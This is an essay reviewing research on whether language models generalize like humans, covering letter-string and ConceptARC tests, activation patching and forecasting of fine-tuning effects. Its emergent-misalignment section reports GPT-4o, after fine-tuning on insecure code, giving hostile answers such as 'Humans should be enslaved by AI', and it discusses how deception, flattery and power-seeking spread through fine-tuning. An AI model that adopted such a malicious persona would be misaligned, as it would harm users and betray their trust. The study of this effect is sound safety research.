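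### When people are fragile too

Both sides of the letter-string dispute assumed that irrelevant changes to a problem shouldn't mislead a good reasoner. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) show that such changes often mislead people. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with two possible completions. In one story, soup is on a stove, someone turns the stove on, and the solver has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on a table instead, it should get colder, but both people and models often say it gets warmer.

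Changing an object that should make no difference also had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1% did. People were right 71% of the time overall, and carelessness doesn't explain most of their errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again. Some of the wrong answers may be reasonable, though. A person may assume that a story mentions the stove because it matters, much as people assume that someone chose the premises of an argument to be helpful.

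Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The correlation was only 0.40 for stories that differed only in an irrelevant object. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were much more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, and resembled them less because they avoided common human mistakes.

Lewis and Mitchell could count the models' failures on altered letter-string problems against human-likeness because people coped with the change. Studdiford and Lupyan's results, by contrast, show people failing too, so a model that always ignores the irrelevant object is less human-like than one that sometimes errs. If they had tested only models, the errors with soup and stew would have looked like one more sign that models don't reason as people do.

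Shared fragility is evidence for a response-pattern claim, but it doesn't establish a shared process. Gemma learned from text written by people who associate stew with stoves, and it could have picked up the association without using it as people do. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were and the match remained, but this rules out only the simplest version of that explanation. Their stories also rely on everyday knowledge of causes, so the results don't show whether people and models are equally fragile when they infer a new rule from examples.

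### ConceptARC-100

Another way to alter a grid puzzle is to keep its rule and change the input grids. A solver that has found the rule should still be able to apply it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a large test of this kind, ConceptARC-100. A program generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts in the original ConceptARC, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in the original.

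The researchers tested eight reasoning models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well when the rule depended on position, scoring 83% on puzzles about the center of a grid. Its scores were much lower when it had to compare or count objects, at 36% on "same and different" puzzles and 33% on counting puzzles.

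Fully solving only 23% of the puzzles is weaker evidence against Qwen than it seems. If Qwen had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So it must have consistently applied something close to the right rule in a fair number of them. In others, it may have found a partial rule that worked for some grids. Three examples may leave too many such rules possible. A much smaller network that the researchers trained on the puzzles fully solved 2% of them after training on three examples of each, and 58% after training on 24.

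The study has no human solvers, so nobody knows what a human-like score would be. A person who understood every rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten grids right in only about 60% of puzzles. The lack of human data also makes it hard to interpret the models' lower scores on the new puzzles, which averaged 31%, compared with 54% on the original ConceptARC. The models may have seen the original puzzles in training, but the new ones may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as stripes over the grid. If people did equally well on both sets, memory would be the more likely explanation for the models' lower scores.

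### Finding a representation

A model's answers to altered problems provide indirect evidence of how it solves them. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look more directly by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. If puzzles with the same concept produce similar activations, the activations evidently reflect something the puzzles have in common.

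Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read the three examples. They compared each puzzle with two others, one that shared its label and one that didn't, and checked which had activations closer to the first puzzle's. The label was either the operation, such as recoloring, moving or removing objects, or the intended concept, such as "inside and outside". If the activations didn't reflect the label, the puzzle that shared it would be closer 50% of the time. In the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, and the puzzle with the same concept was closer 64% of the time. The grouping by operation was almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

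The study doesn't show that the model organizes the puzzles differently from people. One person, given the list of 16 concepts, picked the intended one for 97% of the puzzles. But people asked to sort the puzzles freely might also group them by operation.

The grouping also doesn't show that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles, because a network may compute things that don't affect its answer. Mondorf and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational for this reason.

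### Showing that a representation drives the answer

To show that part of a network affects the answer, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the answer changes. One method is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer changes in the way the copied information implies, the answer depends on that information.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, applied this method to a rule that models infer from examples. Each example has three arbitrary words in one of two patterns, ABA (such as lamp, river, lamp) or ABB (lamp, river, river), and the model must supply the last word of a new example. Wessel builds on a 2025 study by Yang and others, including Taylor Webb from the letter-string dispute, who identified three groups of attention heads, parts of the network that carry information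 from one place in the text to another. The first group turns words into something like variables, the second continues the pattern of variables, and the third retrieves the actual word. Yang and others call this mechanism symbolic because, as in algebra, the same variable can stand for any word.

Gemma 2-2B, a 2024 model, completes the ABA pattern only 1% of the time when the prompt has no examples to show which pattern to follow. Wessel ran the model on a prompt with ten ABA examples and copied the activations of 16 of its 208 heads, all from the second and third groups, into a run without examples. The model then completed the ABA pattern 56% of the time. When the activations came from a run with ABB examples, it completed the ABB pattern 73% of the time on the same prompt without examples. Copying activations from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

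Two results suggest that the copied activations contained the rule rather than the answer. Copying only the heads that retrieve the word raised ABA completions to just 18%. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the second group worked almost as well when the examples shared no words with the new prompt (36%) as when they did (39%). In Gemma and Qwen 3-4B, the rule was more closely tied to the particular words, and only part of the effect carried over to prompts with different words.

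This is much stronger evidence about process than a correct answer or a stated rule, but it comes from three small models and a very simple task. It also covers only the models' side of the comparison with humans. Researchers can't copy activations from one person to another, so they have to infer from behavior whether people use variables the same way.

### Connecting the internals to human answers

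Studdiford and Lupyan tried to combine altering the problems with examining the model's internals, to find which parts of a model make it answer like people. They sorted attention heads by whether they influenced the answer mainly when the researchers changed a relation that matters, such as north to south, or an irrelevant detail, such as a painting to a mountain. They then switched off one kind or the other. In Gemma 4 12B, switching off the heads that respond to irrelevant details quickly reduced the match with human answers. Switching off the heads that respond to the relation reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

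They conclude that the model resembles people because it matches patterns, not because it applies an abstract model of the situation. The experiment shows that these heads contribute to this resemblance, but switching them off also lowered accuracy more than switching off the other heads did. They also tend to be in earlier layers, so the damage may have spread to everything computed later. A stricter control would switch off random heads in the same layers.

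Wessel found that abstract representations drive the answer, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan found that details of content matter most. These findings can both be right, because a model given arbitrary words has little to use except the abstract pattern, while a model given a story about stew on a table can draw on a great deal of knowledge about stew. Wessel also tested whether the model followed the rule, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether it answered as people did. A model may therefore use an abstract rule for one induction problem and associations for the next, so researchers shouldn't assume that a finding about its process on one task holds for others.

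Activation patching could also help settle whether counting was the obstacle in letter-string problems. Wessel found signs of the same mechanism when models solved these problems in the ordinary alphabet. A researcher could take a model with public weights that solves the alphabet problems but fails when symbols replace the letters. They could then copy the activations that carry the rule "move the last item one place forward" from a successful run into a failed one. If the model then gave the right symbol, it had failed to find the rule. If it still gave the wrong symbol, and the same activations worked in other Latin-alphabet problems, it more likely had trouble finding the next symbol in the list, as Webb and colleagues argued. The closest equivalent for people is to tell them the rule in words. If this helped the children who had failed, but the model still failed when supplied with the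 rule, the children and the model would be failing for different reasons.

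## Using human-likeness to predict how a model will generalize

Knowing whether a model reasons inductively like a person might help developers predict its behavior. They can test it in only a tiny fraction of the situations where it will be used. If the model generalizes from what it has learned as people would, human judgment might be a good guide to how it will behave in the untested situations.

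### The argument step by step

A hotel manager tells a new receptionist not to give callers the guests' phone numbers. The manager doesn't need to add that room numbers are private too, because almost anyone would infer that. People can often predict how other people will extend a lesson. If a language model has the same inductive biases as people, they should be able to predict how it will generalize too. A developer could then train or test the model on a few cases and be fairly confident about how it will handle the others.

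The starting point holds only where people agree. Most people would extend the rule to room numbers, but people might disagree about whether to tell a caller that a guest has checked out. In that case, the manager can't predict what a particular receptionist will do, and a model that resembled people perfectly would be no easier to predict.

The claim that the model shares human biases needs evidence from new cases of the kind being predicted. Matching human answers on familiar cases isn't enough, because a model can reach the right answer by a rule nobody intended, as models sometimes did on grid puzzles. The evidence also has to come from the kind of learning the prediction is about, since a model that extends a rule sensibly when the rule is in its prompt may not do so when it learns the rule through fine-tuning.

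A model and a forecaster with the same biases will reach the same conclusions only if they start from the same information. A manager who gives a receptionist instructions knows what the receptionist heard, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of examples may read only a few dozen of them. The model may pick up a regularity that the developer never noticed.

Predicting a model's behavior in untested cases from a few tested ones also assumes that the model resembles people as closely in the untested cases. An average rate of agreement can't establish this, because a model that agrees with people 95% of the time may disagree mostly in unusual situations, which a developer is least likely to have tested.

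### How well people foresee what a model can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied a closely related kind of prediction. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests, with subjects from law to arithmetic.

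People revised their estimates in predictable ways. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, but BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right and 50% for guessing.

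Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to score eight models of the time, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. Let b be the estimated belief that the model will get a question right, and let α be how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one:

score = (sum of b over right answers + α × sum of (1 − b) over wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident in it. At α = 1, a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466). At α = 99, a threshold of 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

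The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The scores at the 99% threshold (α = 99) differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions per model. At this threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it is divided by the number of those questions, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The score mostly measures how much people would have doubted the model on the questions it failed. By that measure, people predict GPT-4's mistakes about as poorly as Alpaca's, although GPT-4 makes fewer of them.

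A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better on any fixed test. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will naturally trust it with single-variable problems too. If people use it for all three kinds of problem equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time, while people who use the first model only for arithmetic will never see a mistake. Real models had similar gaps. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of soccer players who swapped positions in one problem but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

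MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that survey participants were quite good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for a language model. The result for people supports the argument's starting point, that we can predict how other people generalize. Rambachan attributes the difference to models lacking the patterns of expertise that people have. Another possibility is that people have less experience with models, in which case heavy users should now predict them better. The models in the study are also old, and current ones would get many more of the questions right.

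### Reasons to expect people and models to differ

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, give a general reason to expect such failures. They note that "generalization" can mean the process of forming a general idea from examples, the resulting idea, or its use on new cases. People tend to form simple, abstract concepts from a few examples, using common sense and knowledge of causes, whereas neural networks extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The paper argues that because these processes differ, the resulting ideas and their use on new cases differ too. Overgeneralization also typically leads people to stereotype and language models to replace facts with fluent inventions.

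But different processes can lead to the same conclusions, and Ilievski and colleagues accept that people and AI systems can work together effectively even if only their results match. They also contrast people with a broad family of methods, so a developer can't use the contrast to predict where a particular model will depart from human expectations.

Later work on language shows that such a contrast can easily mislead. Ilievski and colleagues list combining known parts into new wholes as a human strength that statistical methods have struggled with. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues, however, that people often depart from rules in ordinary language, so some of the models' apparent failures may be humanlike. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found a clear difference between the two. People had no difficulty generalizing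 a pattern that depended purely on linguistic form, whereas the models generalized by similarity of meaning. Anyone who thinks of language models as manipulating symbols without regard to meaning would probably have predicted the opposite.

### Learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning

Most of the experiments in earlier sections put the examples in the prompt, but developers change a model's lasting behavior mainly by training it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, on a set of invented facts or put the same facts in its prompt.

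One set described fictional celebrities, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Given the description, the model had to pick the right name from four. Gemini got nearly all of these right when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always picked one of those names. It had learned which names tend to end a sentence, and this outweighed the facts about who directed what.

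The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger system. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories modeled on real ones and replaced the words with nonsense, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". After fine-tuning on text about this hierarchy, the model did better than chance at reversing facts, such as turning "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds". Other sentences in the training text may have supported the reversed fact indirectly. Having the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped on the hardest test, in which the text gave only the larger category something belonged to and the model had to infer its properties.

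Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model write out inferences from the training text and added them to the data. How a fine-tuned model generalizes can therefore depend on whether its training text states an inference explicitly, even when that inference already follows from the rest of the text. A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed the film can say who directed it without reading a second sentence.

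These tests mostly involve deduction, and they cover one model that is now two years old. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made a similar comparison for behavior. They strengthened one of 24 traits in a model, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other 23 changed, both with eight examples in the prompt and with fine-tuning on 50. For Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects of the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.16. For the base version of the model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, the correlation was 0.67. Telling a model in its system prompt to show the trait predicted the side effects of fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.58 across two models. A quick test with a prompt may therefore predict the effects of fine-tuning well or poorly, and a developer has to check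 this for each model.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the best-known surprise about fine-tuning, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, one such chatbot replied that "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

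*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, describes the controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The model trained on insecure code also differed from a jailbroken model, because it still refused most harmful requests. GPT-4o behaved badly only some of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so much more often. Training on number sequences that included numbers like 666 produced a similar effect, at least when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

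*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and found that training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had a similar effect. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from other areas.

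The researchers found the effect by chance and were surprised by it, according to The Decoder. Hunter and colleagues count it among several cases in which models generalized in ways researchers did not expect. People therefore failed to predict the effect, at least at first. This doesn't by itself show that the model generalized unlike a human, because the researchers may have been asking themselves the wrong question.

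### An explanation in terms of character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that we can explain the result by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. On their account, a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training determines which one it plays as an assistant. Someone who hides security flaws in a beginner's code is probably malicious, so training on answers that do this shifts the assistant toward malicious characters, who also say hostile things about humanity.

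The account also explains why the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code, since supplying it is then just helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who plays a bully in a school play, and learns to act, and a child who is praised for real bullying, and learns to bully. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides some evidence from inside GPT-4o. It reports a pattern of activity that is strong in quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this pattern increased the misalignment, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment.

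If this account is right, a model could resemble a person learning from the training data or a person inferring what its author is like, and these lead to different predictions. A programmer whose employer made them write insecure code for a month would presumably not come to want humanity enslaved, so GPT-4o learned quite unlike a person. But someone who read the code and had to guess what its author was like might well suspect malice, and the model's generalization resembles this inference. A forecaster would have missed the effect by asking what they themselves would learn from the code, but might have predicted it by asking what kind of person writes such code.

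Marks and colleagues stated this account a year after the original result, so it did not predict that result, though they say that others had discussed the idea before. The account is also hard to refute. When a model makes mistakes no human character would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suggest that it is trying to play a human-like character but lacks the ability. As with counting in the letter-string puzzles, this kind of excuse is useful only if it comes with its own prediction.

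### Rival explanations

Evans's explanation overlaps with this one but puts more emphasis on what the training data leave out. To produce insecure code, the model needs to be malicious only when someone asks for code. But none of the examples show it behaving well on other kinds of requests, so nothing in the training counters a general shift toward malice. He compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new.

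Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that forgetting or unfamiliar data could account for some of the effect without any change of character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. When they rescored a single set of answers with different judge language models and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A low rate of misalignment after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence of a malicious character.

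Sometimes a model brings its training topic into answers to unrelated questions. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model trained on risky financial advice that starts giving such advice when asked "What is your wish?" The post treats this as overfitting rather than a change of personality. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities across eight models and 13 sets of training data by adding harmless comparison data and measuring how much ability the models lost.

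The control in which users asked for insecure code is the strongest evidence that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. The model had to learn much the same code in both cases, so it should have forgotten about as much. Rates of 27% to 35% are also well above Gupta and colleagues' 5%, although the models, questions and scoring all differ. But fine-tuning does change models in ways that have little to do with what it is meant to teach. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back toward how it was before assistant training, whichever trait they were strengthening.

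Human psychology also mispredicts some of their results. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas cooperative people tend to be more agreeable. The side effects also varied with the training method. Those from rewarding traits correlated at only 0.42 with those from fine-tuning on examples. The researchers conclude that the character account points in the right direction but leaves a good deal unexplained.

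### Forecasts made before training

A series of forecasts that researchers can score is stronger evidence about foresight than surprise at one result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. They measured each failure with multiple-choice questions.

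Leading language models are bad at predicting from the training data alone whether fine-tuning will increase a particular failure. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, they ranked the two correctly between 48% and 65% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A system that combined four pieces of information, using a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier outcomes, reached 80%. For two of them, a language model read the data and rated how coherently it pushed toward the failure in question and how strongly it pushed toward misbehavior of any kind. The other two were how often that failure usually increases after fine-tuning and how often the model already showed it. The system also did better than a language model given the results of weaker models trained on the same data.

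Rating whether the data push coherently toward bad behavior is close to asking what sort of character would produce them. Something like the character account may therefore help with forecasting, once past results show how much weight to give it. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well (78.5%) when given the same four numbers, so unaided models seem to have lacked the right information more than the ability to combine it.

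Hunter and colleagues have come closest to testing human-likeness as a predictor. They compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning in two versions of Qwen3.5-9B and in Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
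| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

Predictions based on human psychology did better than chance but far worse than those based on results from other models. The second row is more striking because knowing how a model usually drifts, without considering which trait the researchers were strengthening, was more useful than knowing how that trait relates to other traits in people.

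The comparison isn't entirely fair to human-likeness. The figures for people came from Claude's knowledge of psychological research, not directly from data. They also show which traits tend to occur together in a person, not how someone who learns to be more cooperative changes in other ways. The predictions from other models had an advantage because two of the three models are versions of each other. The methods in the top two rows also require additional training runs, which a forecast based on people doesn't.

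Neither study asked people to make forecasts or to learn the lessons themselves, so the argument from shared inductive biases is still largely untested for fine-tuning.

### A direct test

A researcher could test whether human-likeness predicts how a model will generalize by preparing 60 short lessons, each a set of 20 examples that teach an invented habit. In one, an assistant that runs a fruit stall always rounds prices up. Twenty new questions then measure how far the habit spreads, such as whether the assistant also rounds up weights, delivery times or its own age. The researcher fine-tunes the target model on each lesson separately and records how often it shows the habit on each question.

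The predictions come from three sources. The first is simple features, including how many words a question shares with the lesson and how often the model gave that answer before training. The second is people who study the same 20 examples and then answer the new questions as if they had the job. The third is a different model fine-tuned on the same lessons. The researcher uses 40 of the lessons to fit a formula that combines these sources, then publishes the formula's predictions for the other 20 lessons before training the target model on them. The researcher holds out whole lessons because questions from the same lesson resemble each other, and scores the formula on new lessons because any additional predictor will seem to help on the lessons used for fitting.

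Suppose the results on the 20 new lessons are as follows.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.40 |
| Simple features and human data | 0.46 |
| Simple features and another model | 0.70 |

Suppose also that fine-tuning the target model again, with the examples in a different order, shows that no predictor could do better than about 0.80. Simple features leave 0.40 to explain. Human data account for 0.06 of this, or 15%, and the other model for 0.30, or 75%. Someone who wants to predict the target model should train another model first and survey people only if that is too expensive. The 0.06 gain might also be due to chance, which the researcher can check by repeatedly resampling the 20 lessons.

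The model could still resemble people if the figures came out this way. Human data alone might have an R² of 0.42, a correlation of about 0.65, which would look like impressive evidence of human-likeness, but the simple features would account for most of the same variance. For example, both people and the model might extend the fruit-seller's habit further when a question is also about selling things, and a researcher can see that a question is about selling without testing either. The resemblance would be real, but human data would add little to predictions made from the simple features.

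Combining all three sources would also be worthwhile. If R² rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, the other model's behavior would already contain nearly all the useful information in the human answers. A rise to 0.76 would mean that the human answers add information missing from the other model's behavior.

The researcher should ask people for their own answers and, separately, for predictions of the model's answers. If people and the model shared inductive biases, people's own answers would be a good guide to the model's, but the argument also requires people to realize this. If their own answers match the model's but their predictions don't, the model resembles them more than they think. If only their predictions match, they have learned how models behave and are not relying on likeness.

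### When an unhuman model is easier to predict

Suppose a model applies a lesson to every question that shares a noun with the training examples, and to no others. If it is taught to round up when asked what apples cost, it also rounds up when asked how many apples a recipe needs, but not when asked what pears cost. People would find this absurd, but a developer who discovers the rule can predict the model's behavior, perhaps correctly in 97% of new cases. A second model does what most people would do in 85% of cases and departs from this in the rest, with no pattern that anyone has found. The developer can do no better than predict that the second model will give the human answer, which will be wrong 15% of the time, and can't tell in advance which cases those will be.

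The model that doesn't reason like a human is easier to predict if its rule is simple enough to find with the available tests, if the rule still holds in new kinds of cases, and if the developer trusts it over intuition. Hunter and colleagues measured a modest real example, a tendency to drift in the same direction whatever the lesson. People hardly learn this way, but the drift was a better basis for prediction than human psychology.

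Partial likeness is more useful when there are no test results yet. A developer who knows nothing about either model could reasonably guess that each will round up the price of pears, and would be wrong only about the unhuman one. Partial likeness is also enough if the exceptions are easy to recognize. If the second model differed from people only on questions about time, the developer could use human judgment to predict its other answers and test those questions separately.
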